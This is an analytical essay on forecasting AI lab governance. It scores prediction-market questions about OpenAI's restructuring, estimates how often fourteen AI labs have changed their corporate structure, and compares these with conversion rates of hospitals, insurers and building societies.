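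This distinction did not fit what OpenAI had done, because the nonprofit's Class N stock gives it both control through shares and authority under the company's charter. The author had assumed it would have only one of these.

One trader then quoted the Delaware attorney general's statement that the nonprofit had "the sole power and authority to appoint" directors. The price was 38% after that comment was posted. Another trader called it "a very clear no", and the price fell to 4%. This all happened within about a day, and the Delaware statement was public throughout, so traders were mostly changing their minds about the question's wording.

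On 29 October the author announced that they did not consider the condition met but would not resolve the market before the year ended. Afterwards the price was 9%, higher than before the author sided with the traders who said no. A market this small can move by a few points for no particular reason, but traders could also reasonably have worried that the author would change position again.

Polymarket avoided the dispute by requiring much less for a yes. Any one of three changes was enough: OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, it removed its profit caps, or the nonprofit gave up control. OpenAI did the first two. These rules are easy to apply, but a yes is almost no evidence of who controls the company.

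The deadline matters too. An earlier Polymarket contract with the same rules expired at the end of March 2025, and Struct's records show "no" trading at about 99.5 cents. A trader who bought "yes" on that contract would have lost money, even though the change happened seven months later.

### Resolution criteria that avoid the dispute

A good question covers one of the five dimensions and ties the answer to a power that someone can look up in a document. This template is for the appointment of the board, the dimension that causes the most trouble:

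> Between [start date] and [end date], will [controlling body] lose the power to appoint a majority of the directors of [company]? The body has this power if it can fill a majority of the board's seats without anyone else's consent, whether through the charter, a special share class, ordinary shares or a contract. It also has this power if it runs the company directly, with no separate board. It doesn't matter whether the body uses the power, or whether the same people sit on both boards. A loss counts from the day it takes legal effect, not from an announcement, a signed agreement or a regulatory filing. If another company takes over most of the business, the question applies to that company. The evidence, in order of priority, is the charter filed with the state, filings with the securities regulator, statements by an attorney general, and news reports that cite these documents. If the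 evidence is secret or contradictory at the deadline, [named person or panel] will decide within 30 days and publish reasons.

This gives a clear answer in each of OpenAI's cases. The nonprofit had the power under the 2019 structure, would have lost it under the December 2024 plan, and kept it in October 2025. It would lose the power if it gave up the Class N stock.

The rule on legal effect is included because platforms treat this point differently, and sometimes contracts on the same platform do too. Polymarket's for-profit contract required the change to have officially occurred. Its contract on an acquisition of OpenAI, also listed by Struct, counted an announced agreement even if the purchase never went through. Either rule is workable, but a forecaster who misses the difference will assign the wrong probability to one of the contracts.

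The last two rules resemble those in two Good Judgment Open questions about California ballot measures that could affect OpenAI's conversion. Forecasters gave one measure a 23% chance of collecting enough signatures in *In 2026, will the proponent of the California Charitable Assets Protection Act* (2025), and the other a 35% chance in *In 2026, will the proponent of the California Public Benefit AI Accountability* (2025). Both questions name California's Secretary of State as the official whose announcement decides the answer, and explain what happens if the Secretary extends the deadline.

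The other four dimensions need a different test in place of the first two rules:

- For legal form, the company becomes another type of legal entity, or it gains or loses PBC status.
- For profits, the company adds, removes or changes a cap on any investor's return.
- For ownership, a named holder's share of the equity crosses a stated percentage, such as 20%.
- For the mission, the wording of the purpose clause in the legal charter changes. Tax returns and websites do not count.

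The template doesn't count changes that weaken a controlling body without removing its main power. A forecaster who cares about those changes needs a second question that lists the specific powers. For OpenAI, it could list the decisions that require the OpenAI Foundation's written approval. A licence-and-hire deal also needs its own question, because a company's staff can leave while the controlling body keeps all its powers over the company.

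### What the platforms forecast

Metaculus, a platform that combines individual predictions into a community forecast, opened the question *Before 2026, will OpenAI's commercial operations cease to be governed* (2024) in January 2024, two months after the nonprofit's board fired Altman. In December 2024, the month OpenAI published its plan to end nonprofit control, the community forecast was 90%, from 33 forecasters. By October 2025 it was 3.9%, and another reading that year, from 70 forecasters, was 2.5%.

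If the answer is no, as the attorneys general's account of the terms implies, the 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 and the 2.5% forecast scores 0.0006. But OpenAI's commercial company now has its own board, so someone reading the question literally could argue that the nonprofit's board no longer governs it. The answer would then be yes, and the scores would be 0.01 and 0.95.

The mission question has a similar weakness. The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI Inc. change its mission statement before the following years?* (lbiii, 2023) covered several deadlines. In December 2024 the community gave a 7% chance of a change before 2025 and a 28% chance of one before 2026. The first resolved no, which is unsurprising with less than a month left. The forecast for the second had dropped to 5% by October 2025. The following month, Altman signed a tax return that reworded the mission, so the 5%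 forecast scores 0.0025 if the legal charter counts as the mission statement and 0.90 if the tax return does.

Forecasters came closer on the size of the nonprofit's stake. The Manifold market *What stake will OpenAI's non-profit have in its for-profit arm, if restructured?* had only four traders, but they expected the nonprofit to get 25% of the shares, and it received 26% of the equity. They also expected it to get 34% of the voting shares, which was eight points too high if each ordinary share carries one vote. That error matters little because the nonprofit exercises control through its Class N stock. They forecast that it would get 14% of the profit, which was too low because uncapped ordinary stock pays all holders in proportion to their stakes.

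A stock market listing is easier to define. Good Judgment Open's *Will shares of OpenAI trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025) accepted any route to a listing and excluded digital tokens and derivatives linked to the shares. Its forecasters put the probability at 37% in January 2026. Traders in Manifold's *Will OpenAI go public in 2026?* put it at 24% in May. On 3 June, two days after Anthropic filed confidentially for its own listing, Polymarket's price was 71%, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI IPO by December 31 2026?*.

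EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027, so all three questions are very likely to resolve no. The Polymarket traders seem to have been right that OpenAI was about to file, since it announced its own filing five days later, but wrong about how quickly it would list.

The scores below use the terms of the recapitalisation and OpenAI's current listing plans as the outcomes, and leave out the disputed mission deadline.

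| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board stops governing OpenAI's business before 2026 (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Same question | October 2025 | 3.9% | No | 0.0015 |
| OpenAI becomes a for-profit outside nonprofit control by end of 2025 (Manifold) | 28 October 2025 | 38% | No | 0.14 |
| Same question | December 2025 | 7% | No | 0.005 |
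| OpenAI's mission changes before 2025 (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 7% | No | 0.005 |
| OpenAI lists before 2027 (Good Judgment Open) | January 2026 | 37% | Very likely no | 0.14 |
| OpenAI lists in 2026 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 24% | Very likely no | 0.06 |
| OpenAI lists by end of 2026 (Polymarket) | June 2026 | 71% | Very likely no | 0.50 |

### Obsolete's four predictions

In May 2025, on the day OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, Obsolete published four predictions about what would follow. Obsolete's writer graded three of his own predictions in *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, published when the recapitalisation closed.

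| Prediction, May 2025 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will replace the profit caps with ordinary, uncapped stock | It did | True |
| OpenAI will not have to repay $26.6 billion to investors | SoftBank approved the rest of its investment | True |
| The nonprofit will receive tens of billions for the loss of the caps | It received equity worth $130 billion | False |
| The nonprofit will spend the money largely on OpenAI services for charities and governments | It pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience | Not borne out so far |

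The first prediction was the easiest, since Altman had already promised a "normal capital structure where everyone has stock" in his letter that day. The second was more impressive because OpenAI had not explained the refund terms. SoftBank's approval is good indirect evidence that the second prediction was correct, though OpenAI did not publish the investors' waivers.

The author was strict in marking the third prediction false. He attributed the error to OpenAI's rising valuation, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. In January 2025 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $340 billion, and 26% of that is $88 billion, which would have made the prediction true. He predicted the type of deal well but misjudged its size badly. A forecaster could avoid this problem by predicting the percentage instead of the dollar amount.

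The author gave no probabilities, so the predictions have no Brier score. If he had put 80% on each of the three he marked, the average would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. At 60% it would be 0.23. Three predictions with one miss are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from an ordinary one.

### The question on Anthropic's trust

Most of the public questions on lab governance concern OpenAI. One that does not is Manifold's *Will Anthropic have a major conflict involving its unique corporate structure*, which runs until 2030. Its author had the 2023 dismissal of Altman in mind and listed five examples of events that would count:

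- Anthropic's board removes the chief executive.
- Investors demand a change to the structure and get it.
- The company runs out of money because the Long-Term Benefit Trust refuses to change and investors stay away.
- The company reorganises before the trust gains a majority of the board seats, and the trust never gets voting control.
- The company closes voluntarily over safety concerns that the trust raised.

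The market probability was 51% in April 2025, 53% in July 2025 and 39% in April 2026. Some of this fall is due to the shorter time left, which would have reduced the probability from 53% to roughly 47% if the hazard rate had stayed constant. The rest suggests that traders had become somewhat less worried about a conflict, but it could also be noise, since there were only 41 traders and they were betting play money.

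The market's probability is hard to use for forecasting structural change. The market could resolve yes if a board removed a chief executive for reasons unrelated to the trust, without changing any rules. If the trustees and shareholders quietly agreed to abolish the trust, it might resolve no unless investors had demanded the change. One trader also noted in the comments that companies often fail for lack of funds, and that it would be hard to show the trust was the cause.

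Anthropic's November 2026 listing is a good test of the wording. It changed ownership by bringing in public shareholders, and voting power by giving the founders extra votes. But the trust still elects a majority of the board, and investors got no extra votes. The listing is not a conflict by the examples given, yet anyone asking whether Anthropic had kept its original governance structure would want to know about it.

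### Why the 90% forecast missed

The Metaculus forecasters may have missed because they assumed OpenAI would carry out its plan and gave too little weight to those who could stop it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have gone to court, Microsoft could have refused to agree, and a judge was considering Musk's request to block the restructuring. Forecasters could have known about all four obstacles in December 2024.

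To have a 90% chance of surviving four independent obstacles, the plan would have needed a 97% chance of getting past each one. A 10% risk at each would have reduced its overall chance to 66%. The obstacles were not really independent, since the two attorneys general were in touch and would probably have reached similar views, so the overall chance would have been somewhat higher. Even so, a 90% forecast left very little room for an objection, let alone a delay. A trader on the earlier Manifold market quoted a Wall Street Journal report from autumn 2024 that investors in that year's funding round had given OpenAI two years to complete the change. The plan could therefore have met the investors' deadline without being completed by the end of 2025.

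OpenAI's retreat in May 2025 fits this explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that it followed talks with the two attorneys general. Some forecasters also appear to have simply based their forecasts on the plan. In Manifold's *Will the for-profit arm of OpenAI be shut down or otherwise separated*, one commenter quoted OpenAI's December announcement and concluded that a yes was likely. That market later stood at 11%.

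The other explanation is that the wording decided the result. This is clearly true of the Manifold for-profit market, where the price fell by 34 points in about a day while people argued over one phrase. It explains the Metaculus forecast less well, because the wording stayed the same as the forecast fell from 90% to 3.9%, and in that time OpenAI publicly abandoned the part of the plan that the question was about.

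The question's wording determined which part of OpenAI's plan the forecasters were predicting. OpenAI did not carry out that part, but it did become a PBC and end the profit caps. If Metaculus had asked whether OpenAI would change its legal form before 2026, the same 90% forecast would have scored 0.01.

The blockers therefore account for most of the forecasting error. Forecasters could have reduced it by giving each dimension its own probability and asking who had both the power and a reason to object to each change. The attorneys general supervise charities, so they were most likely to defend the nonprofit's power over the board. They had less reason to oppose the PBC form, because OpenAI could write a charter that kept that power intact.

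### How much these questions reveal about skill

The governance and for-profit questions all concern one restructuring. Someone who misjudged the attorneys general would have got several of these questions wrong at once, so together they amount to roughly one independent test. The listing questions add a second test, and the Anthropic market is still open.

One test is weak evidence of overconfidence. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten. Suppose an overconfident forecaster is wrong four times in ten. A miss is then four times as likely from the overconfident forecaster, a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that Metaculus forecasters were overconfident about lab governance should raise it to 50% after this miss. Counting five related questions as five separate misses would wrongly multiply the odds by 1,024, making overconfidence seem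 nearly certain.

The good scores need the same caution. By October 2025 OpenAI had been saying for five months that the nonprofit would stay in control, so a forecast of 3.9% took little foresight. Comparing forecasts is most useful when they were made at the same time, with the same information and under the same rules, but these platforms allow few such comparisons. Even the three listing forecasts come from different months, and the company's plans changed between those months.

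Forecasting platforms tend to open questions about labs that are already in the news. A lab that keeps its structure for years without a dispute may never get a question, so the share of platform questions that resolve yes is a poor guide to how often labs change their structures.

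## Counting how often AI labs have changed their structure

Fourteen of the best-known AI labs have made a total of 14 structural changes since 2010, but only two of those changes took control away from the people who originally had it. Over three years, these base rates give a lab a 44% chance of changing its structure in some way and a 10% chance of its original controller losing control.

### The rules for the count

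It is best to fix the rules before looking at outcomes, since it is tempting to include a lab because it changed. A company qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- It started as its own company, and not as a team inside a larger technology firm.
- Its founders set out to build general-purpose AI by training their own large models.
- Investors, an owner or a buyer put at least $100 million into it.
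- It spent at least a year training its own models before December 2026.

The first condition excludes Meta's AI teams and Google Brain, Google's in-house research group. The last excludes Discovery Loop, a PBC that Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean was starting in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). More than fourteen companies meet all four conditions, but the table includes only labs whose ownership journalists have followed closely and leaves out smaller developers such as Cohere, Baichuan and StepFun. This selection probably raises the rate.

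A completed transaction counts as a structural change if it does any of the following:

- It alters the lab's legal form, its PBC status or a cap on its investors' profits.
- It changes who can appoint a majority of the directors, or sets up a body that will later have that power.
- It merges the lab with another organisation or gives it a new owner.
- It lists the lab's own shares on a stock exchange.
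- It is a licence-and-hire deal that takes away the lab's leaders.

Ordinary funding rounds, resignations, abandoned plans and changes at a parent company do not count. Several steps in one transaction count once.

The observation period for each lab runs from its founding to 5 December 2026. It ends earlier for the three labs that made licence-and-hire deals, because they then stopped training frontier models. DeepMind and xAI stay in the count after their sales because they still train such models for their new owners.

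| Lab | Founded | Founding form | Changes | Lab-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | September 2010 | Ordinary company | Sale to Google, January 2014; merger with Google Brain, April 2023 | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Nonprofit | Capped-profit company, 2019; recapitalisation, October 2025 | 11.0 |
| Zhipu | June 2019 | Ordinary company | Listing, January 2026 | 7.5 |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | PBC | Trust with a special share, 2023; listing, November 2026 | 5.9 |
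| Character.AI | November 2021 | Ordinary company | Licence-and-hire deal with Google, August 2024 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax | Early 2022 | Ordinary company | Listing, January 2026 | 4.9 |
| Adept | Early 2022 | Ordinary company | Licence-and-hire deal with Amazon, June 2024 | 2.4 |
| Inflection | Early 2022 | PBC | Licence-and-hire deal with Microsoft, March 2024 | 2.0 |
| xAI | March 2023 | PBC (Nevada's version) | End of PBC status, May 2024; merger with X, March 2025; sale to SpaceX, February 2026 | 3.7 |
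| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | Ordinary company | None | 3.7 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Ordinary company | None | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Ordinary company | None | 3.4 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ordinary company | None | 2.5 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | PBC | None | 1.8 |
| **Total** | | | **14 changes** | **71.4** |

### DeepMind under Google

Of the labs that gave up control, DeepMind has the longest record since doing so. Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million, and its managers later tried to win back some independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal story that they proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. It had paid for the lab and was still covering its losses, so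 it had little reason to agree. Instead, DeepMind got an ethics board, staffed mostly with Google executives, to review its work.

Two years later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described the result as "a single, focused unit" in a message to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023). The merger counts as a structural change because two organisations became one, although Google remained in control.

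The count excludes DeepMind's August 2026 reorganisation, a borderline case, because neither the lab's owner nor its legal form changed. Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman, and Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive. The lab's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over daily operations as a Google senior vice president reporting to Pichai. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind engineers said Google was absorbing the lab, and one called the move a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

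DeepMind's founders lost control of the company once, in 2014, when Google bought it. Its owner has decided every structural change since, and the only attempt to regain control failed.

### xAI and its single controller

xAI has changed its structure more often than any other lab in the table, and Elon Musk has controlled it throughout. It began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, compared this choice with the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI. Most outsiders learned of it only the following year, when CNBC reported on the Nevada records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts.

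xAI then acquired the social network X on 28 March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as between "entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both sides. Money was probably one motive for the second merger. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI's holding company had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue.

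SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). In its filing, the company expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, and his special share class elects a majority of the board. The listing was a change at xAI's parent, so it does not count here. A looser rule would count it as xAI's fourth change.

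Another change may come soon. Popa (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger talk turns serious after the IPO*, reported that on its first day of trading, SpaceX raised the idea of absorbing the carmaker Tesla. Talks were under way by late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimated that Musk would have about 74% of the votes in the combined company if the special shares carried over. Musk, xAI's original controller, would remain in charge even after that merger.

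### The labs that lost their leaders

Three labs made licence-and-hire deals within five months in 2024. In March, Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. It also hired most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Inflection's investors kept their shares, and the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. The UK's competition regulator treated the deal as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company, and cleared it.

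In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several of his colleagues, and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said its original plan would have required raising much more money.

Character.AI lost its founders, and its ownership also changed. In August, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired the two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google in 2021. Part of the money bought out Character.AI's investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Nolan reports that Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

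All three labs were competing with much richer companies, and each would have needed far more money to keep training frontier models. DeepMind was in a similar position before its sale. A founder who controls a lab can stop outside investors from taking over, but that is little help when the founder wants to leave for a company with more computing power.

### The listings in Hong Kong

Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spin-off from Beijing, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It had first become a joint-stock company, a step that counts as part of the listing. MiniMax, from Shanghai, listed the next day with a share structure that gives its founder's shares extra votes. Both companies sold shares to the public without handing control to a new owner.

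DeepSeek and Moonshot AI stayed private. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it needed no outside investors at the start. Moonshot did take outside investment, and by 2024 Alibaba owned about 36% of it. A stake that size can give an investor a lot of influence, but not, on its own, the power to appoint a majority of the board.

### The labs that have not changed

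The founders of the French company Mistral still run it. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11% of the company, becoming its largest shareholder but not gaining control.

Safe Superintelligence came closer to a change. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and hired Gross after Sutskever refused. If Sutskever had also joined Meta and Meta had taken a licence, the table would include a fourth licence-and-hire deal.

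Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, controls Thinking Machines. Under the terms of its first large funding round, her vote on the board equals all the other directors' votes plus one, according to Palazzolo and Mascarenhas in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*. She can therefore win any board vote alone. For example, she can block the company from accepting a takeover offer or firing executives, according to Palazzolo in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*.

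Investors may try to change this arrangement. The investor Nnamdi Okike said in Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals complete board control* (2025) that it "invalidates the core function of the board". The article predicted that if a company with such terms performed only moderately well, later investors would ask for more conventional terms.

Thinking Machines is now raising one of those later rounds. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was in talks in September 2026 to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. A Russian business report in November, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026), put the valuation at $40 billion and noted that a third of the team had left. At that valuation, Nvidia would own less than a tenth of the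 company, so Murati's position depends more on the terms she accepts than on the size of Nvidia's stake.

### The rate of any structural change

The table has 14 changes in 71.4 lab-years, or 0.196 a year. To convert a yearly rate into a three-year probability, the formula is

probability = 1 − exp(−3 × rate)

A rate of 0.25 a year, for example, gives a 1 − exp(−0.75), or 53%, chance of at least one change within three years. The formula gives slightly lower results than multiplying yearly probabilities because it allows for changes at any moment. The labs' rate of 0.196 gives a 44% chance.

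Fourteen changes are few enough that chance could noticeably affect the estimated rate. If changes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and an observed count of 14 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 7.7 to 23.5 for the expected count. Dividing by 71.4 lab-years gives 0.11 to 0.33 changes per lab per year, or a 28% to 63% chance that a lab changes its structure at least once in three years.

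This calculation keeps a lab under observation after each change, so the result is not strictly a hazard rate. Counting only each lab's first change, and excluding its years after that, gives 9 changes in 43.1 lab-years and a three-year probability of 47%. The two methods give similar results, so labs with several changes, such as xAI, don't explain the high rate.

### The rate of losing the original controller

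The narrower count includes only cases where the person or body that originally controlled the lab can no longer appoint a majority of its board. A lab can lose its original controller only once, so we stop counting its lab-years when that happens. DeepMind therefore contributes 3.3 lab-years instead of 16.2, and the total drops to 58.5.

The two losses are DeepMind's sale in 2014 and Character.AI's deal in 2024. At Inflection and Adept, the leaders left, but no new owner took over the board. The OpenAI Foundation still appoints OpenAI's directors, and Musk still controls xAI. Two losses in 58.5 lab-years is a rate of 0.034 per lab per year, which gives a lab a 10% chance of a loss over three years, with a 95% interval from 1% to 31%.

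Some of these judgements could reasonably go the other way. Treating the founders' departure as a loss of the lab's controller would add Inflection and Adept to the count and raise the probability to 19%. Anthropic set up its trust two years after its founding, and its founders and investors thereby gave up their say over most of the board. The count treats the trust as the original controller because the founders designed it to hold that power, and the forecast is about whether the trust keeps it. Treating the trust's creation as a loss would give roughly 15%.

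| Version of the count | Changes | Lab-years | Rate per year | Three-year probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural change | 14 | 71.4 | 0.196 | 44% | 28–63% |
| First change only | 9 | 43.1 | 0.209 | 47% | 25–70% |
| Any change, without licence-and-hire deals | 11 | 71.4 | 0.154 | 37% | 21–56% |
| Any change, without xAI | 11 | 67.7 | 0.162 | 39% | 22–58% |
| Any change, before 2023 | 2 | 28.9 | 0.069 | 19% | 2–53% |
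| Any change, since 2023 | 12 | 42.5 | 0.282 | 57% | 35–77% |
| Loss of the original controller | 2 | 58.5 | 0.034 | 10% | 1–31% |
| Same, with Inflection and Adept as losses | 4 | 58.5 | 0.068 | 19% | 5–41% |

Which event is counted matters more than any other choice in the table. If a forecaster took the figure that labs change their structures 44% of the time and applied it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over Anthropic's board, their starting estimate would be more than four times too high.

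### Why the rate is uncertain

Labs changed their structures about four times as often from 2023 onwards as before. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since investors then began to offer much larger sums and larger companies began to compete for the same researchers. For a forecast to 2029, the recent 57% is probably a better starting point than 44%, because that money is still available.

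But three of the 12 recent changes were listings, and a listed lab cannot list again unless it first goes private. Excluding those three lowers the probability to about 47%, which is a fairer starting point for Anthropic, Zhipu or MiniMax.

Loss of control has not become more common in the same way. There was one case in about 20 lab-years before 2023 and one in about 39 since, which is too few to show a trend in either direction.

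Age may matter too. Both losses happened to labs between two and four years old, and no lab has lost its original controller after turning four. But the table covers only about 13 lab-years in which a lab was that old and still had its original controller, which is too few to show that older labs are safe. When no events have been observed, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% range for the yearly rate at 3 divided by the number of years observed. Here that is 0.23 a year, which would still allow a 49% chance of a loss within three years.

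Narrower reference classes run into the same difficulty sooner. Four labs began as PBCs, and one of them, xAI, dropped the status. Counting each lab until it dropped the status or its record ended, the four total 10.9 lab-years, which gives an estimated 24% probability that a lab drops the status within three years. The 95% interval runs from below 1% to 78%. This class resembles Anthropic more closely than the full table does, but it is too small to be of much use by itself.

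The intervals also assume the changes were independent. Several clearly were not, so the true uncertainty is wider. Musk decided all three of xAI's changes. The licence-and-hire deals came in quick succession and for similar reasons, and lawyers and founders could copy the Inflection deal once Microsoft had shown it worked.

Adding omitted labs could raise or lower these estimates. Cohere, Baichuan and StepFun would add roughly 15 lab-years, and if none of them had changed its structure, the probability of any change would fall from 44% to 39%. Labs that were bought by larger companies are easier to forget. MosaicML, a startup that trained its own language models and sold tools for doing so, was about two and a half years old when the software company Databricks bought it for $1.3 billion in 2023. Including that sale would raise the probability of losing the original controller from 10% to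 14%. Labs that ran out of money before they became well known are also missing, and their number is hard to estimate.

Private companies can also change their rules without telling anyone, as xAI did. The investment firm Variant's essay *AI Governance* points out that a Delaware PBC owes its regular reports only to its shareholders and that no outside body has to review them, so these reports are not much help in finding such changes. One undiscovered change among the fourteen labs would raise the three-year probability of any change from 44% to 47%. An undiscovered loss of control would have a larger effect, raising the three-year probability of a loss of control from 10% to 14%, but it is much harder to hide because a new owner usually wants people to know who is in charge.

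## Base rates from nonprofits and mutuals that became ordinary companies

Only two of the fourteen labs lost their original controller, too few for a precise forecast, but older industries provide more cases. Thousands of hospitals, insurers, mortgage lenders and stock exchanges once had no ordinary shareholders, and hundreds later gained them. The hospitals and most health insurers were nonprofits or public bodies. The rest were mutuals, which belong to their customers or members. Turning a mutual into a shareholder-owned company is called demutualisation.

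| Class | Period | Number at risk | Converted | Rate per year | Three-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nonprofit and public hospitals | 1991–2019 | 5,064 | 509 | 0.4% | 1% |
| Same, from a separate study | 2003–2010 | About 4,000 | 237 | 0.8% | 2% |
| Blue Cross health insurers | 1994–2003 | 63 | 14 | 2.8% | 8% |
| 15 largest US life insurers | 1997–2001 | 15 at most | 5 | At least 8% | At least 22% |
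| All UK building societies | 1987–2000 | About 130 | 10 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 15 largest UK building societies | 1987–2000 | 15 | 10 | 5.7% | 16% |
| Stock exchanges | 1993–1999 | 52 | 15 | 4.9% | 14% |

Most of these rates come from totals, using the formula

rate = −ln(1 − share converted) / years

For example, 14 of 63 Blue Cross insurers converted over nine years, which gives an annual rate of −ln(0.778) / 9, or 2.8%. The conversion dates of the largest building societies are public, so their rate is the number of conversions divided by the number of society-years, which are counted in the same way as lab-years.

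### Hospitals

Hospitals are the closest legal match for a lab controlled by a charity, because state attorneys general supervise both. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) followed 5,064 American hospitals that began as private nonprofits or government hospitals. Between 1991 and 2019, 509 of them became for-profit, or about 18 a year.

Most of the organizations that converted were in financial trouble, and conversion was often the last alternative to closing. Sloan's *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (2002) describes case studies of sixteen hospitals that changed ownership in the 1990s. All but one reported financial stress or expected it soon, and the nonprofits that became for-profit wanted to raise money by selling shares. Very few changed ownership because they wanted a different mission.

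State law also made a difference, but only where it let state officials block a conversion. Herpfer and colleagues scored each state from 0 to 3, with one point each if a conversion might need approval from the attorney general, approval from another state agency, or a "certificate of need" (a state's permission for large investments or changes of ownership in health care). Hospitals converted less often in states with higher scores. Rules that required only advance notice, a public hearing, a non-binding opinion or later monitoring had no measurable effect.

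Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, found the same pattern in hospital takeovers. Hospital systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals a year, and the rate for comparable nonprofits was about two percentage points lower. The gap was 1.1 points in states that did not require approval and 3.7 points in states that did. Requiring only notice again had no significant effect. The approval rules reduced takeovers of strong and weak hospitals alike, which suggests that they worked mainly by discouraging buyers from trying. However, struggling nonprofits were more likely to close in states with approval rules.

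In the best-known study of how conversion affects patients (*JAMA*, 2014), Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The hospitals that converted tended to be small or medium-sized, Southern, and urban or suburban, and few were teaching hospitals, according to Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014).

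The 631 hospitals were a matched sample, so the study alone does not give a conversion rate. Sloan counted 4,956 community hospitals in 1999, and Herpfer and colleagues say about four in five hospitals are nonprofit or public, so roughly 4,000 could have converted. The resulting rate of 0.8% a year is twice the long-run average. The two studies may have counted conversions differently, and conversions were also unevenly spread over time.

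### Blue Cross health insurers

The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans are local health insurers that share a brand. They had been losing customers to for-profit rivals, and enrolment fell from 87 million in 1980 to 66 million in the 1990s, according to California Healthline's *Blue Cross/Blue Shield*. In June 1994 their national association stopped requiring members to be nonprofits. Beaulieu, a Harvard Business School researcher, counted 14 conversions by 2003, with a few more pending. The number of plans fell from 63 in 1996 to 41 in 2003, partly because of mergers, so the rate in the table is probably a little low.

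The association's rule applied nationally, but each plan also had to meet its own state's requirements. The American Prospect reported that Georgia passed a law in 1995 that made conversion much easier. Georgia's regulators let the local plan convert without setting aside any charitable assets for the public. Meanwhile, according to Relias Media, Ohio's legislature was debating a bill to give the attorney general more power over nonprofits that sold more than 20% of their assets to for-profit firms.

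### Life insurers

*Demutualization in the Life Insurance Industry* reports that five of the fifteen largest American life insurers, including the largest, Metropolitan, demutualised between 1997 and 2001, as did ten other major insurers. Some of the fifteen largest already had shareholders, so the rate among the mutuals was higher than the 8% in the table. But starting the count in 1997, when the wave began, raises the rate. The industry saw the insurer UNUM's conversion about a decade earlier as "a blip", according to CFO magazine.

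Researchers disagree about what predicted conversion among mutual insurers. *The Demise of the Mutual Organizational Form* (Erhemjamts and Leverty, 2010) found that access to capital, operating efficiency and tax savings all mattered. An earlier study by Carson and colleagues found that insurers with more spare cash and larger surpluses were more likely to convert, which seems to conflict with the idea that they converted because they were short of capital. Both findings could be right, since a well-funded insurer may still want more money to buy competitors.

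Some states also allowed a halfway form, the mutual holding company, in which the policyholders' mutual controls an insurance company that can sell shares to investors. Supporters said this would help insurers raise capital, but Racz thought the laws had flaws that no amendment could fix (*New York University Law Review*, 1998). The form has lasted, and Zawacki (2024) describes it as routine among regional property insurers. It is the closest older equivalent to OpenAI's present structure, in which a foundation controls a company that sells shares.

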